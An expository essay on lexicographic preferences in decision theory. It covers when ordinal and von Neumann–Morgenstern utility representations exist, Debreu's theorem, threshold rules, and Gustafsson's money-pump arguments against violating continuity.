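# Lexicographic preferences, the limits of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, and continuous approximations in models of adversaries

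## What it means to rank one goal strictly above another

An agent has lexicographic preferences when one of its goals takes strict priority over the others. It compares options on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. The name comes from the dictionary, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to order words with the same first letter. A company that accepts no extra risk of bankruptcy for any amount of expected profit has lexicographic preferences. So does a believer who would give up any sum of money, or their life, before neglecting a religious duty.

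Economic models usually assume that a person will give up some of one good in exchange for enough of another. *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) traces this idea back at least to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Lexicographic preferences are the textbook case in which it fails. They also complicate the usual practice of describing an agent by a single utility function, to a degree that depends on what the modeller wants the function to do.

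### The ordering

Decision theorists start from comparisons between pairs of options. They write A ≽ B if the agent considers A at least as good as B, A ≻ B if it considers A strictly better, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. A preference ordering, as used here, is complete and transitive. Complete means that the agent can compare any two options, so A ≽ B, B ≽ A, or both. Transitive means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

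Philosophers have questioned whether rationality requires completeness or transitivity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the doubt about completeness with an agent who must compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and who may have no view. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which an agent who would swap A for B, then B for C, and would then pay to swap C for A ends up back at A with less money.

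A lexicographic ordering passes both tests. Someone who puts long life strictly above literacy has a definite answer to the encyclopedia's question and never trades in a circle. The agent compares such goods without hesitation, so it is misleading to call them incommensurable, as people sometimes do.

For two goods, let (x₁, x₂) stand for a bundle with x₁ units of the first good and x₂ of the second. Then

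(x₁, x₂) ≻ (y₁, y₂) if and only if x₁ > y₁, or x₁ = y₁ and x₂ > y₂.

For n goods in order of priority, x ≻ y if and only if there is some position i with xᵢ > yᵢ and xⱼ = yⱼ for every j < i. That is, the agent prefers the bundle with more of the first good on which the two differ. Things the agent wants less of, such as deaths, enter with a minus sign.

Consider the bundles (5,3,3), (5,1,6) and (3,5,3). The first two tie on the first good with 5 units each, and both beat the third bundle, which has only 3. The second good breaks the tie, 3 against 1. The ranking is therefore

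(5,3,3) ≻ (5,1,6) ≻ (3,5,3).

An agent who added up the units would have chosen (5,1,6), whose total is 12 against 11 for each of the others. The lexicographic agent never compares amounts of the third good, because the first two goods settle the ranking. The ranking also depends on the order of the goals. If the third good came first and the first good last, the same rule would give (5,1,6) ≻ (3,5,3) ≻ (5,3,3).

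### Utility for sure outcomes

A utility function assigns a real number to each option. It is an ordinal representation of the agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for the three bundles above would represent the same preferences as 900, 7 and −2.

For a finite set of options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an ordinal representation exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. A lexicographic agent with a finite menu therefore does have a utility function, and it is easy to write one down. If each good comes in whole units from 0 to 9, the function

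u = 100x₁ + 10x₂ + x₃

gives the three bundles 533, 516 and 353. It treats each bundle as a three-digit number. The trick works because the gap between one level of the first good and the next has room for every possible combination of the other two. If the goods are continuously divisible there is no such room, and the economist Gerard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued function, continuous or otherwise, then represents the ordering.

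### Lotteries and the four axioms

Ordinal utility contains too little information to guide choices under risk. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of two prizes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of prizes with utilities 0 and 5. The first gamble has the higher average utility, 3 against 2.5. But because an ordinal scale records only the order of the prizes, the modeller can relabel the 5 as a 10, which gives the second gamble the higher average.

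In von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the agent ranks lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and p(c) is the probability that lottery p gives to outcome c. The mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives each outcome c the probability αp(c) + (1 − α)q(c). The theory treats this mixture as the same lottery as a two-stage gamble in which a first draw selects p with probability α and q with probability 1 − α, and the agent then plays the selected lottery.

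John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern asked when an agent's ranking of lotteries amounts to maximising the average value of a utility function. The modern form of their answer has four axioms, which apply to all lotteries p, q and r.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle. If p ≻ q ≻ r, there is a number γ between 0 and 1 with γp + (1 − γ)r ~ q.
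- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which the agent prefers. If p ≻ q and 0 < α ≤ 1, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r, and likewise with ~ in place of ≻.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's original list of axioms looked different. Fishburn (1988) explains in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* that they worked with classes of equally good options without telling the reader. Doing so took part of the independence axiom for granted. Several later versions of the axioms exist, and the weaker forms of continuity are usually called "Archimedean".

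If an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, there is a utility u(c) for each outcome such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(c)u(c) ≥ Σ q(c)u(c).

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by such an average satisfies the axioms. The average is called an expected-utility representation of the person's preferences. The function u is unique up to scale and origin, so a second function u′ describes the same preferences exactly when u′ = au + b for some a > 0 and some b. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way.

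The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses three holidays to illustrate how utility is measured. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead, Bangkok must have utility 4, which is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok's utility describes how the traveller chooses between gambles, and need not measure how much pleasure a week there would bring.

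Continuity makes this measurement possible because it guarantees that the traveller has a point of indifference to find. A lexicographic ordering over lotteries can satisfy the other three axioms, but its strict priority violates this one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, thought continuity plausible because, however desirable an event may be, "one can make its influence as weak as desired" by making its probability small enough. But when an agent ranks one goal strictly above another, any difference in the chance of achieving the first, however small, outweighs any gain on the second.

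Later theorists have been less enthusiastic about the continuity axiom. Fishburn calls it "more a concession to our system of real numbers" than an intuitive part of rationality, though he grants that it has some common sense behind it. Blume and colleagues report a similar complaint, that economists may have adopted it for mathematical convenience. The money-pump argument supports transitivity but not continuity. An agent that violates only continuity may have extreme values, but it is hard to show from that alone that the agent is incoherent.

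### Two questions about representation

An agent with lexicographic preferences can have a ranking of sure outcomes that an ordinal utility function represents, even though its ranking of lotteries has no expected-utility representation. The common statement that lexicographic preferences "have no utility function" doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of representation.

Blume and colleagues give an example, taken from the economist John Chipman, in which the possible outcomes are ruin and various positive levels of wealth. The agent first minimises the probability of ruin, and among lotteries with the same probability of ruin it maximises expected wealth, counting ruin as −1. Offered a choice between 2 units of wealth for certain and a lottery with a 99 percent chance of 10 units and a 1 percent chance of ruin, it takes the 2 units because they carry no risk of ruin. A second agent,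 which maximises only expected wealth and also counts ruin as −1, takes the lottery because its expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 = 9.89, which is more than 2.

Yet the two agents rank sure outcomes identically. Both prefer 10 units to 2 units and 2 units to ruin, so the same ordinal utility function represents both. The first agent's strict priority shows only in its choices under risk, and expected utility cannot represent those choices.

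Any expected-utility representation contains an ordinal one, because a sure outcome is a lottery with probability 1 on that outcome. If preferences have no ordinal representation, as with Debreu's continuously divisible goods, they have no expected-utility representation either. With finitely many outcomes, preferences can have an ordinal representation but no expected-utility one. Many applied models are finite, such as those in which an attacker chooses among a dozen targets, so Debreu's theorem is not relevant to them. Whether expected utility can represent these preferences depends on whether the attacker would run a small risk on its first goal for a large gain on the second.

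### Large weights and thresholds

A strict priority differs from a very large weight, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose two goods come in whole units from 0 to 9, and an agent maximises the expected value of Wx₁ + x₂. For any weight W of 10 or more, this agent ranks sure bundles exactly as a lexicographic agent does. Suppose it must then choose between (1,0) for certain and a gamble that always yields 9 units of the second good but carries a risk r of losing the unit of the first. The sure bundle is worth W and the gamble is worth W(1 − r) + 9, so the agent accepts the gamble whenever r is below 9/W.

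With a weight of 10, it will run a risk of almost 90 percent, which hardly looks like priority, and with a weight of 1,000 it will still run a risk of just under 0.9 percent. Raising the weight shrinks the acceptable risk but never brings it to zero, while the lexicographic agent accepts none. Without the cap of 9 units on the second good, an agent with a weight of 1,000 would even give up a unit of the first good with certainty in exchange for 1,001 units of the second.

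Another departure from strict priority is a threshold rule, which gives the first good priority only up to some level t. For example, when a person has less drinking water than they need to survive, no sum of money makes up for a missing litre, but above that level an extra litre is an ordinary purchase. Formally, the rule replaces x₁ in the lexicographic rule with min(x₁, t). Another version counts only whether the agent has reached t.

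With a threshold of 4 on the first good, (3,5,3) falls short and still comes last. With a threshold of 3, all three bundles pass and the second good decides, so (3,5,3) moves from last to first and the ranking becomes (3,5,3) ≻ (5,3,3) ≻ (5,1,6). A modeller who mistakes a threshold for an unlimited priority can therefore get some of an agent's choices backwards once the agent's basic requirement is met.

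Making the first goal a threshold does not restore continuity. An agent that first maximises the probability of reaching a target level of wealth, and only then considers expected utility, would not accept even a slightly lower probability in exchange for any gain in expected utility. Chipman used a rule of this type to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Blume and colleagues show more generally that any preference that depends on whether the agent meets a constraint has a lexicographic form. This includes much ordinary planning, since engineers and regulators often set a limit first and optimise within it.

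### Where the theory comes from

The lexicographic order was implicit in Georg Cantor's work on ordered sets. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their book in 1944 and added the proof of their utility theorem in the second edition of 1947. They also briefly mentioned lexicographic utility late in the book. Most later work rests on two results published in *Decision Processes* in 1954, one by Debreu and one by the mathematician Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity axiom and replaced the single utility with an ordered list of utilities. Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gave a simpler derivation of such a list for lotteries, and in 1974 he surveyed the scattered literature in *Lexicographic Orders, Utilities and Decision Rules*.

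## Checking whether a single utility function can exist

A modeller checks whether a single utility function can describe an agent by looking first at the sure outcomes and then at the lotteries over them.

1. Could a list, finite or endless, include every sure outcome? If so, the agent has an ordinal representation, and the modeller can go on to the lotteries.
2. If no list could include them all, as with continuously divisible goods, is there a smaller set of outcomes that a list could include and that separates all the others? If not, the agent has no utility function of either kind, and the check ends.
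3. Are there outcomes A ≻ B ≻ C such that any chance of A, however small, with C otherwise, beats B for certain? If so, no expected-utility representation exists. If the agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms, one does.

A set is countable if a list could include all its members. The whole numbers are countable, and so are the rational numbers (fractions), because we can list them in order of numerator plus denominator. Cantor proved that the real numbers are not countable, even those between 0 and 1, and this difference causes the trouble with divisible goods.

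### Two divisible goods

If a bundle can be any pair of real numbers and the agent ranks bundles lexicographically, no utility function represents the ranking. The usual proof assumes that such a function, U, exists and derives a contradiction.

- For every quantity x of the first good, the agent prefers (x,1) to (x,0). So U(x,1) > U(x,0), and the numbers between them form an interval of positive length.
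- If x′ is greater than x, the agent prefers (x′,0) to (x,1), so U(x′,0) > U(x,1). The interval for x′ therefore lies entirely above the interval for x, and no two intervals overlap.
- Every interval of positive length contains a rational number. Choosing one from each interval gives a different rational number for every real number x.
- There are too few rational numbers for that, because they are countable and the real numbers are not. So U cannot exist.

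The proof doesn't assume that U is continuous, so it also rules out discontinuous utility functions. It needs only two levels of the second good. Here they are 0 and 1, and in the version Dean teaches to economics students in *Utility Maximization 2*, they are 1 and 2.

A counting argument also shows the problem. The modeller can rescale all the utilities to lie between 0 and 1 without changing their order. At most 9 of the non-overlapping intervals can then be longer than 1/10, at most 99 can be longer than 1/100, and so on, so there can be only countably many intervals. But the agent needs one for every possible quantity of the first good, and there are uncountably many such quantities.

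A lexicographic agent is never indifferent between two different bundles, so a utility function would have to give each bundle its own number. There are enough real numbers to do this, since Cantor also showed how to give every point of a plane its own point on a line. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) generalises Cantor's method to construct preferences that rank every pair of bundles strictly and still have utility functions.

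For quantities below 1, a simple way to do this is to interleave the decimal digits. The bundle (0.52, 0.17) then has utility 0.5127, and (0.51, 0.99) has utility 0.5919. An agent with this utility function compares the first digit of the first good, then the first digit of the second good, then the second digit of the first good, and so on, so it prefers (0.51, 0.99). A lexicographic agent prefers (0.52, 0.17), because it compares every digit of the first good before any digit of the second. A single decimal can't list the digits in that order, because the second good's digits would have to come after an endless string of digits for the first.

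Even a priority that only breaks ties can prevent a utility function from existing. Suppose a car buyer ranks cars by the sum of their safety and fuel economy scores, and breaks ties by economy. Among cars with the same total, the buyer prefers one with all its points in economy to one with all its points in safety, and prefers any car with a higher total to both. A utility function would therefore have to give each total its own interval of values, with no overlap between intervals. If the total can be any positive real number, this is impossible, because only countably many such intervals fit on the real line. Yet the total alone predicts all of the buyer's choices except those between tied cars, so the lack of an exact utility function doesn't mean that an ordinary one would predict badly.

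### Where the ranking jumps

Continuity for preferences over sure outcomes is different from the continuity axiom for lotteries, though the two are easy to confuse. A preference over bundles is continuous if small enough changes in the quantities never reverse a strict preference.

Lexicographic preferences over divisible goods fail this condition. The agent prefers each of the bundles (1,0), (1/2,0), (1/3,0) and so on to (0,1), because each contains some of the first good. As n grows, the bundles (1/n,0) approach (0,0), which the agent considers worse than (0,1). If U were continuous, U(1/n,0) would approach U(0,0). Since each U(1/n,0) is greater than U(0,1), U(0,0) would have to be at least U(0,1), which contradicts the agent's preference for (0,1) over (0,0). Dean proves more generally that any preference with a continuous utility function is continuous.

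This argument is easier than the one with intervals, but it shows less, because some discontinuous preferences have utility functions. For example, an agent might care only about how many whole units of a good it has. Its ranking jumps at every whole number, but a discontinuous utility function, the quantity rounded down to a whole number, represents that ranking.

Lexicographic preferences are discontinuous, but they satisfy a weaker form of continuity. In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) call two alternatives totally different if they differ on every attribute, and call a preference mildly continuous if small enough changes never reverse a strict preference between totally different alternatives. For example, a lexicographic ranking places (0.01, 0) above (0, 1), and still does after any change of less than 0.005 in each quantity. Arbitrarily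 small changes can reverse the ranking only when two bundles tie on the first good. For instance, (0, 1) ranks above (0, 0), but adding any amount of the first good to (0, 0) reverses the order.

Goswami and colleagues argue that such jumps matter little when the options differ by clear margins. In their example, two Samsung phones sold in Canada for $479.99 and $599.99. A buyer whose first priority is price chooses the cheaper phone, and would still choose it if the other phone's price fell slightly.

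### When a utility function for sure outcomes exists

If the outcomes are countable, the modeller can construct an ordinal utility function by listing them and assigning each a number in turn. The first outcome gets 0. Each later outcome gets the same number as any earlier one that the agent considers equally good. Otherwise it gets the number halfway between those of the outcomes just above and just below it in the ranking so far, using 1 if none is above it and −1 if none is below it.

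Suppose the list begins (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1/2,0), (1/3,0), (1/4,0). The first bundle gets 0. The second is better, so it gets 1/2, halfway between 0 and the upper limit of 1. The third is better still, so it gets 3/4. The bundle (1/2,0) ranks between (0,1) and (1,0), so it gets 5/8. The next two get 9/16 and 17/32. The modeller can always find a number for the next bundle, because there is another real number between any two. Any two outcomes both appear somewhere on the list, so once the modeller has reached the later one, their numbers are in the right order.

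The method fails for divisible goods only because the bundles cannot all be put in a list. It works for all bundles whose quantities are rational numbers, so a lexicographic agent that faces only those bundles has an ordinal utility function, even though there are infinitely many levels of the first good between any two.

The utility function is still discontinuous. As n grows, the bundle (1/n,0) approaches (0,0), which has a utility of 0, but the utility of (1/n,0) stays above 1/2, the utility of (0,1). Lexicographic preferences over rational quantities therefore have a utility function but no continuous one.

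A utility function can represent a lexicographic ranking if the first good has a smallest unit, even if the second is divisible. For example, if the first good comes in whole units n and the second is a quantity y ≥ 0, the function n + y/(1 + y) represents the ranking exactly. Many quantities in applied work have a smallest unit. Money comes in cents, and an attacker kills or captures a whole number of people. A utility function also exists if the first goal is a threshold rule that counts only whether the agent has reached its target, because that goal has just two levels.

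For uncountable sets, Mandler attributes the exact condition to the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and to Debreu (1954). A complete and transitive preference has an ordinal representation if and only if there is a countable set Y of outcomes such that

whenever a ≻ b, some y in Y satisfies a ≽ y ≽ b.

A countable order-dense subset is a countable set of outcomes such that, for any two outcomes the agent ranks differently, at least one member of the set ranks between them or level with one of them.

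Given the markers, listed as y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, we can construct a utility function. An outcome scores 1/2ᵏ if it is at least as good as yₖ, and another 1/2ᵏ if it is strictly better. Its utility is the sum of its scores. If a ≻ b, then a scores at least as high as b on every marker and strictly higher on the marker between them, so a has the higher utility.

Conversely, an agent with a utility function always has a countable set of markers. One such set contains an outcome with utility between each pair of rational numbers, where one exists, and an outcome from the upper end of each gap between two neighbouring utility values. This set is countable because there are countably many pairs of rational numbers and, since the gaps do not overlap, countably many gaps.

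Lexicographic preferences over two divisible goods fail this condition. For every x, the agent prefers (x,1) to (x,0), so some marker must rank between them or equal to one of them. Any such marker contains exactly x units of the first good, so every real number x needs its own marker, and a countable set can't contain that many.

### Debreu's theorem

Looking for order-dense subsets directly can be hard, but Debreu's representation theorem gives a simpler sufficient condition. If a complete and transitive preference over bundles of divisible goods is continuous, it has a continuous utility function. The theorem also holds when the available bundles form any convex set, meaning one that contains the line segment between any two of its points.

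Dean first shows by repeated halving that if a ≻ b, the agent ranks some other bundle strictly between them. Suppose that no bundle on the line from a to b ranks strictly between them. Then the midpoint is either at least as good as a or no better than b. If it is at least as good as a, it replaces a as one end of the segment, and otherwise it replaces b. With repeated halving, the two ends converge to a single bundle z. By continuity, z is at least as good as a and no better than b, so b is at least as good as a, which contradicts a ≻ b.

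The bundles with rational quantities are countable, and every bundle has rational bundles as close to it as one likes. Since the preference is continuous, some rational bundle close to the middle bundle also ranks strictly between a and b. The rational bundles can therefore serve as the markers, and a utility function exists.

Lexicographic preferences pass the first of these steps but fail the second. For instance, every bundle ranked between (√2, 0) and (√2, 1), such as (√2, 1/2), has exactly √2 units of the first good. Since √2 is irrational, no bundle with rational quantities of both goods ranks between them.

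Showing that the utility function can be continuous takes further work. A utility function may skip numbers even when the preference order doesn't require it. For example, its values might run from 0 up to but not including 1, then continue from 2. Subtracting 1 from the higher values removes that jump without changing the order. Debreu's Gap Lemma guarantees that the modeller can remove all such jumps at once. Debreu's first proof of the theorem contained an error, which he corrected in 1964. *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma* (2010) gives a short argument that starts from the usual construction of utility on countable sets.

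The theorem defines closeness by the quantities in the bundles. One can also define it by the agent's ranking, using the order topology. The bundles (1/n,0) then never come close to (0,0), because (0,1) always ranks between them. Varma (1989), in *The Existence and Continuity of Utility Functions*, discusses the result that every preference with a countable order-dense subset has a utility function that is continuous in the order topology. So lexicographic preferences over rational bundles do have a continuous utility function in this weaker sense, but this is little help to a modeller who wants small changes in the quantities to have small effects on utility.

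### Errors in textbooks

Some textbooks leave out the condition on the set of outcomes. In a second note from the same year, *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, Varma (1989) criticises the finance economists Eugene Fama and Merton Miller for claiming that comparability (completeness) and transitivity are enough for a utility function to exist when the alternatives are bundles of n divisible goods. The lexicographic ranking of two divisible goods is a counterexample.

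Varma points out that a utility function can fail to exist even when there is only one good. For example, the alternating digits of a quantity between 0 and 1 can form two numbers, so that 0.1900 becomes (0.10, 0.90) and 0.1091 becomes (0.19, 0.01). An agent that ranks quantities by comparing these pairs lexicographically has complete and transitive preferences but no utility function, for the same reason as before. It prefers 0.1091 units to 0.1900, a preference that is unlikely for a good like bread or money. If an agent always prefers more of a single good to less, the quantity itself is a utility function.

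A list of utilities applied in order of priority does not always solve the problem either. Varma notes that even a countably infinite list is too short for some preferences. Ordinary lexicographic preferences are much simpler, since they need only one utility for each good. Over n divisible goods, no single utility function represents them, but n comparisons describe them completely. Mandler therefore considers the existence of a single utility function a poor measure of how simple a preference is.

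Aryal (2025) makes a related mistake in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*. He cites Szpilrajn's theorem, which says that any partial order can be extended to a complete one, and infers that at least one utility function can represent any incomplete preference. But the complete order may have no utility function. For example, the lexicographic order on the plane has none, and extending it changes nothing because it is already complete. The inference is valid when the set of outcomes is countable.

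### Lotteries over three outcomes

If the sure outcomes pass the check, the modeller turns to the lotteries. Three outcomes are enough to show how strict priority rules out expected utility. Let A be the bundle (1,0), B the bundle (0,1) and C the bundle (0,0), so A ≻ B ≻ C. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by the probability of A and uses the probability of B only to break ties.

This agent prefers any lottery with a probability p > 0 of A, and C otherwise, to B for certain. If it had an expected-utility representation u, then

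p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(C) > u(B) for every p > 0.

As p falls towards 0, the left-hand side approaches u(C), so u(C) must be at least u(B). But the agent prefers B to C, which requires u(B) to be greater than u(C), so no such u exists.

Making u(A) very large does not help, for the same reason that a very large weight falls short of strict priority.

The agent violates the continuity axiom because no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. A mixture with any chance of A is better than B, and C alone is worse. The agent also violates the weaker Archimedean version of the axiom, which requires only that some mixture with a positive chance of A be worse than B.

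Independence still holds. Take two lotteries p and q, and mix each with a third lottery r, giving r the weight 1 − α. The difference between the two mixtures in the probability of A is

[αp(A) + (1 − α)r(A)] − [αq(A) + (1 − α)r(A)] = α[p(A) − q(A)].

The terms in r cancel, and multiplying the difference by a positive α changes neither its sign nor whether it is zero. The same is true of the probability of B, so the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranked p and q. For example, it prefers a 0.1 percent chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain. Suppose a coin toss first gives it an even chance of receiving A, whichever option it chooses. The choice is then between a 50.05 percent chance of A and a 50 percent chance of A, and it still prefers the first.

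No other formula can replace expected utility here, because no real-valued function on these lotteries represents the agent's ranking. For every probability a below 1, the agent prefers the lottery that gives A with probability a and B otherwise to the one that gives A with probability a and C otherwise. The agent prefers any lottery with a higher probability of A to both. Each value of a therefore needs its own interval of utilities, as each quantity of the first good did before. For the same reason, theories that distort probabilities but still assign every lottery a single number cannot represent this ranking.

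This result also clarifies a remark by Blume and colleagues that a numerical representation is no longer possible if one drops the Archimedean axiom. Dropping an axiom only means no longer assuming it, so an agent that satisfies the remaining axioms may still satisfy this one and have an ordinary expected-utility representation. The representation is impossible when the agent violates the axiom.

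*Independence and indifferent points imply continuity* (Bauch, 2024) provides a test for three outcomes. If independence holds, a single case of indifference between two different lotteries guarantees an expected-utility representation. Each lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. Independence implies that the agent is indifferent among all lotteries on the line through the two indifferent lotteries, and likewise on every parallel line. These lines fill the triangle, so each lottery can be ranked by a single number, the position of its line. The strict agent above fails the test because it is never indifferent between two different lotteries.

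The test has two limits. It needs more cases of indifference when there are more outcomes. With four outcomes, it needs three equally good lotteries that do not lie on one line. A single case of indifference is not enough, because an agent might be indifferent between outcomes C and D and still give A strict priority over B. The modeller must also have reason to believe that independence holds. Bauch describes an agent with lexicographic preferences over lotteries, except that it is indifferent among all lotteries that give the top prize with probability exactly 1/2. This agent is indifferent in many cases, but its preferences have no expected-utility representation.

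### Stating the domain

A utility function can represent lexicographic preferences over any countable set of sure outcomes. No utility function can represent them over bundles when the first good is continuously divisible and the second has at least two levels, or represent the strict ranking of lotteries over A, B and C. The common statement that lexicographic preferences "have no utility function" is therefore true only in some cases.

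An agent can rank sure outcomes lexicographically and still obey all four axioms over lotteries. The agent in Chipman's example does so by maximising expected wealth. This is possible whenever an ordinal utility function represents the ranking of sure outcomes, because the agent can maximise that function's expected value. The modeller therefore cannot infer from the ranking alone that the agent violates the continuity axiom, unless no ordinal utility function represents the ranking.

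A single utility function can exist even when the ranking of sure outcomes is discontinuous, as with lexicographic preferences over rational quantities. Hosoya (2023) notes in *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires no measure of closeness between outcomes. Its continuity condition concerns only the probabilities, and the outcomes could be anything.

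A further condition is necessary if the modeller also wants the utility function to be continuous in the quantities. An obvious candidate is that preferences must not reverse when lotteries approach a limit, even if the prizes grow without bound, but Hosoya shows that this is too strong. An agent that maximises expected money prefers a 1/n chance of 2n dollars to 1 dollar for certain, because the lottery is worth 2 dollars on average. As n grows, the lottery approaches a certainty of getting nothing, which the agent considers worse than 1 dollar. The agent therefore violates the condition, much as a lexicographic agent does with the bundles (1/n,0). Only agents with bounded utility can satisfy it, which excludes common choices such as √x and log x. Hosoya therefore proposes a weaker condition, which applies the same requirement separately within each of a sequence of growing sets of outcomes.

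Whether a utility function exists also depends on which probabilities are available. If lotteries can use only rational probabilities, there are countably many lotteries over A, B and C, so the strict agent's ranking of them has an ordinal utility function. The ranking still has no expected-utility representation, because the probabilities can be arbitrarily small. But if every probability had to be a multiple of 1/1,000, utilities of 1,001 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C would reproduce the strict agent's choices exactly.

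## Giving up continuity and using several utilities in order

No single utility function can represent an agent that gives one goal strict priority when it chooses between lotteries. The modeller can either keep the continuity axiom and approximate the agent with an ordinary utility function, or give up the axiom and describe the agent exactly, using more than one number for each lottery.

*The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) shows that adding any of three versions of continuity, including the Archimedean one, to completeness, transitivity and independence gives expected utility. An agent that satisfies the other three axioms therefore satisfies all three versions of continuity or none, so it does not matter which version the modeller gives up.

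### Everyday risks

A common objection to strict priority is that nobody lives by it. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), argues that a person who put lifespan strictly above all other goods would have to spend all their time and money on protecting themselves, and could not take the smallest risk for the greatest joy. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a similar example of someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but will not accept any chance of sudden death for a chance of the second bar. A person who claims these preferences but crosses a road to buy a second bar does not actually have them.

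This is good evidence about survival, because nearly everything a person does slightly changes their chance of dying. It is weaker evidence about goals that most actions don't affect. It is also only evidence about what people are like, since someone who did live as Caplan describes might be miserable without being irrational.

In the same post, Caplan accepts a ranking that he does call lexicographic, the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that morality takes precedence over prudence, and prudence over desire. Huemer's reason is that a correct prudential judgement already accounts for the person's desires, and a correct moral judgement already accounts for their self-interest. Weighing the desire against the judgement afterwards would count the desire twice.

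Several readers correctly replied that this is not a lexicographic ordering. Suppose that morality allows a person to break a promise if keeping it would cost them more than $10,000. Moral judgement then still determines what the person should do, but that judgement includes a trade-off between the promise and money. One reader asked why weighing self-interest should rule out absolute principles. It doesn't, since a person could consider their own interests and find that they never outweigh a duty. But the duty's priority would then come from the weights the person chose, and Huemer's point about double counting would not support it.

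### Rare ties

Another objection is that a lexicographic agent's lower goals rarely affect its choices, because exact ties on the first goal are rare. Suppose the first goal is for a plan to succeed, and each plan's chance of success is equally likely to be any whole number of millionths. Two plans then have about a one-in-a-million chance of tying. Otherwise, the agent chooses as if it had no second goal, and an ordinary utility function can describe such an agent. If thinking takes effort, the agent would usually do better to estimate the chances of success more precisely than to consider its second goal.

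This objection doesn't show that strict priority is irrational either, only that a modeller may gain little by dropping continuity. The gain depends on how often options tie on the higher goal for a reason, rather than by chance. The colour of someone's socks has no effect on whether they keep a promise, so all colours tie on promise-keeping and the person can choose the one they like. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a planning agent puts safety above reward. From one starting point, the route on the left is safer, so the agent takes it and gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both routes are equally safe, so the agent goes right for the reward. Lower goals also matter if the first goal is a duty the agent can finish.

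The remedy of treating near-ties as ties can make the agent's preferences go in a circle. Suppose the agent ignores any difference of less than one percentage point in the chance of success. Plans A, B and C have chances of 90.0, 90.6 and 91.2 percent, and yield 3, 2 and 1 units of the second good. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, because it treats each pair as tied on the chance of success and the first plan in each pair yields more of the second good. But it prefers C to A, because C's chance of success is 1.2 points higher.

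Rounding every chance to the nearest whole percent avoids the circle but violates independence. A plan with a 90.6 percent chance is preferred to one with a 90.4 percent chance, because the chances round to 91 and 90. If a coin toss first halves both chances, they become 45.3 and 45.2 percent, which both round to 45, so the preference now depends on the second good and may reverse.

### Money pumps

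Gustafsson argues that rationality requires all four axioms of expected utility, mostly on the ground that an exploiter could take advantage of anyone who violates them. In his argument for independence, for example, an agent who violates the axiom makes a series of trades and ends up with a prospect that is worse, however events turn out, than one it could have had for free. His argument for continuity is weaker, and he calls it "almost a money-pump argument". It has two parts because an agent can violate the axiom in two ways.

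The Lexi-Optimist Pump targets an agent that prefers any chance of A, with C otherwise, to B for certain, where B is better than C. The agent currently has C, and an exploiter offers it a chance of A for a fixed payment of, say, $1. The agent pays for a one-in-a-thousand chance, and it would pay the same for one in a billion. The exploiter keeps the dollar and will almost certainly never have to hand over A.

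The Lexi-Pessimist Pump applies to an agent that prefers B for certain to any lottery between A and C, however likely A is. Such an agent would pay a fixed amount to eliminate any risk of C, no matter how small. The person with the candy bars would pay $1 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of sudden death, and another $1 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance.

The agent doesn't suffer a sure loss in either case, since it gets a real chance of A, or a real reduction in risk, for its money. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle, Limit Unexploitability. It forbids an agent to pay a fixed amount when it could have declined for free and is arbitrarily likely to end up with what declining would have given it, minus the payment. He finds this principle compelling, though perhaps less so than the ban on sure losses.

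He also describes Stochastic Leximin, an ordering that violates continuity but does not expose an agent to a sure loss through a money pump. It ranks lotteries by the probability of the worst outcome, with lower probabilities ranked higher. If those probabilities are equal, it compares the probabilities of the next-worst outcome, and so on. It is complete and transitive and satisfies independence.

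An agent that prefers A to C by an infinite amount might reply that a dollar is a fair price for any chance of A. Gustafsson answers that the agent should then pay any finite amount for an arbitrarily small increase in the chance of A, which "seems fanatic". But he grants that infinite differences may justify such behaviour, and he concludes that his argument is compelling for agents that have no rationally allowed infinite differences in their preferences. This concedes most of the point, because choices between lotteries can show an infinite difference only through a strict priority. The argument will therefore convince mainly those who already consider strict priority irrational.

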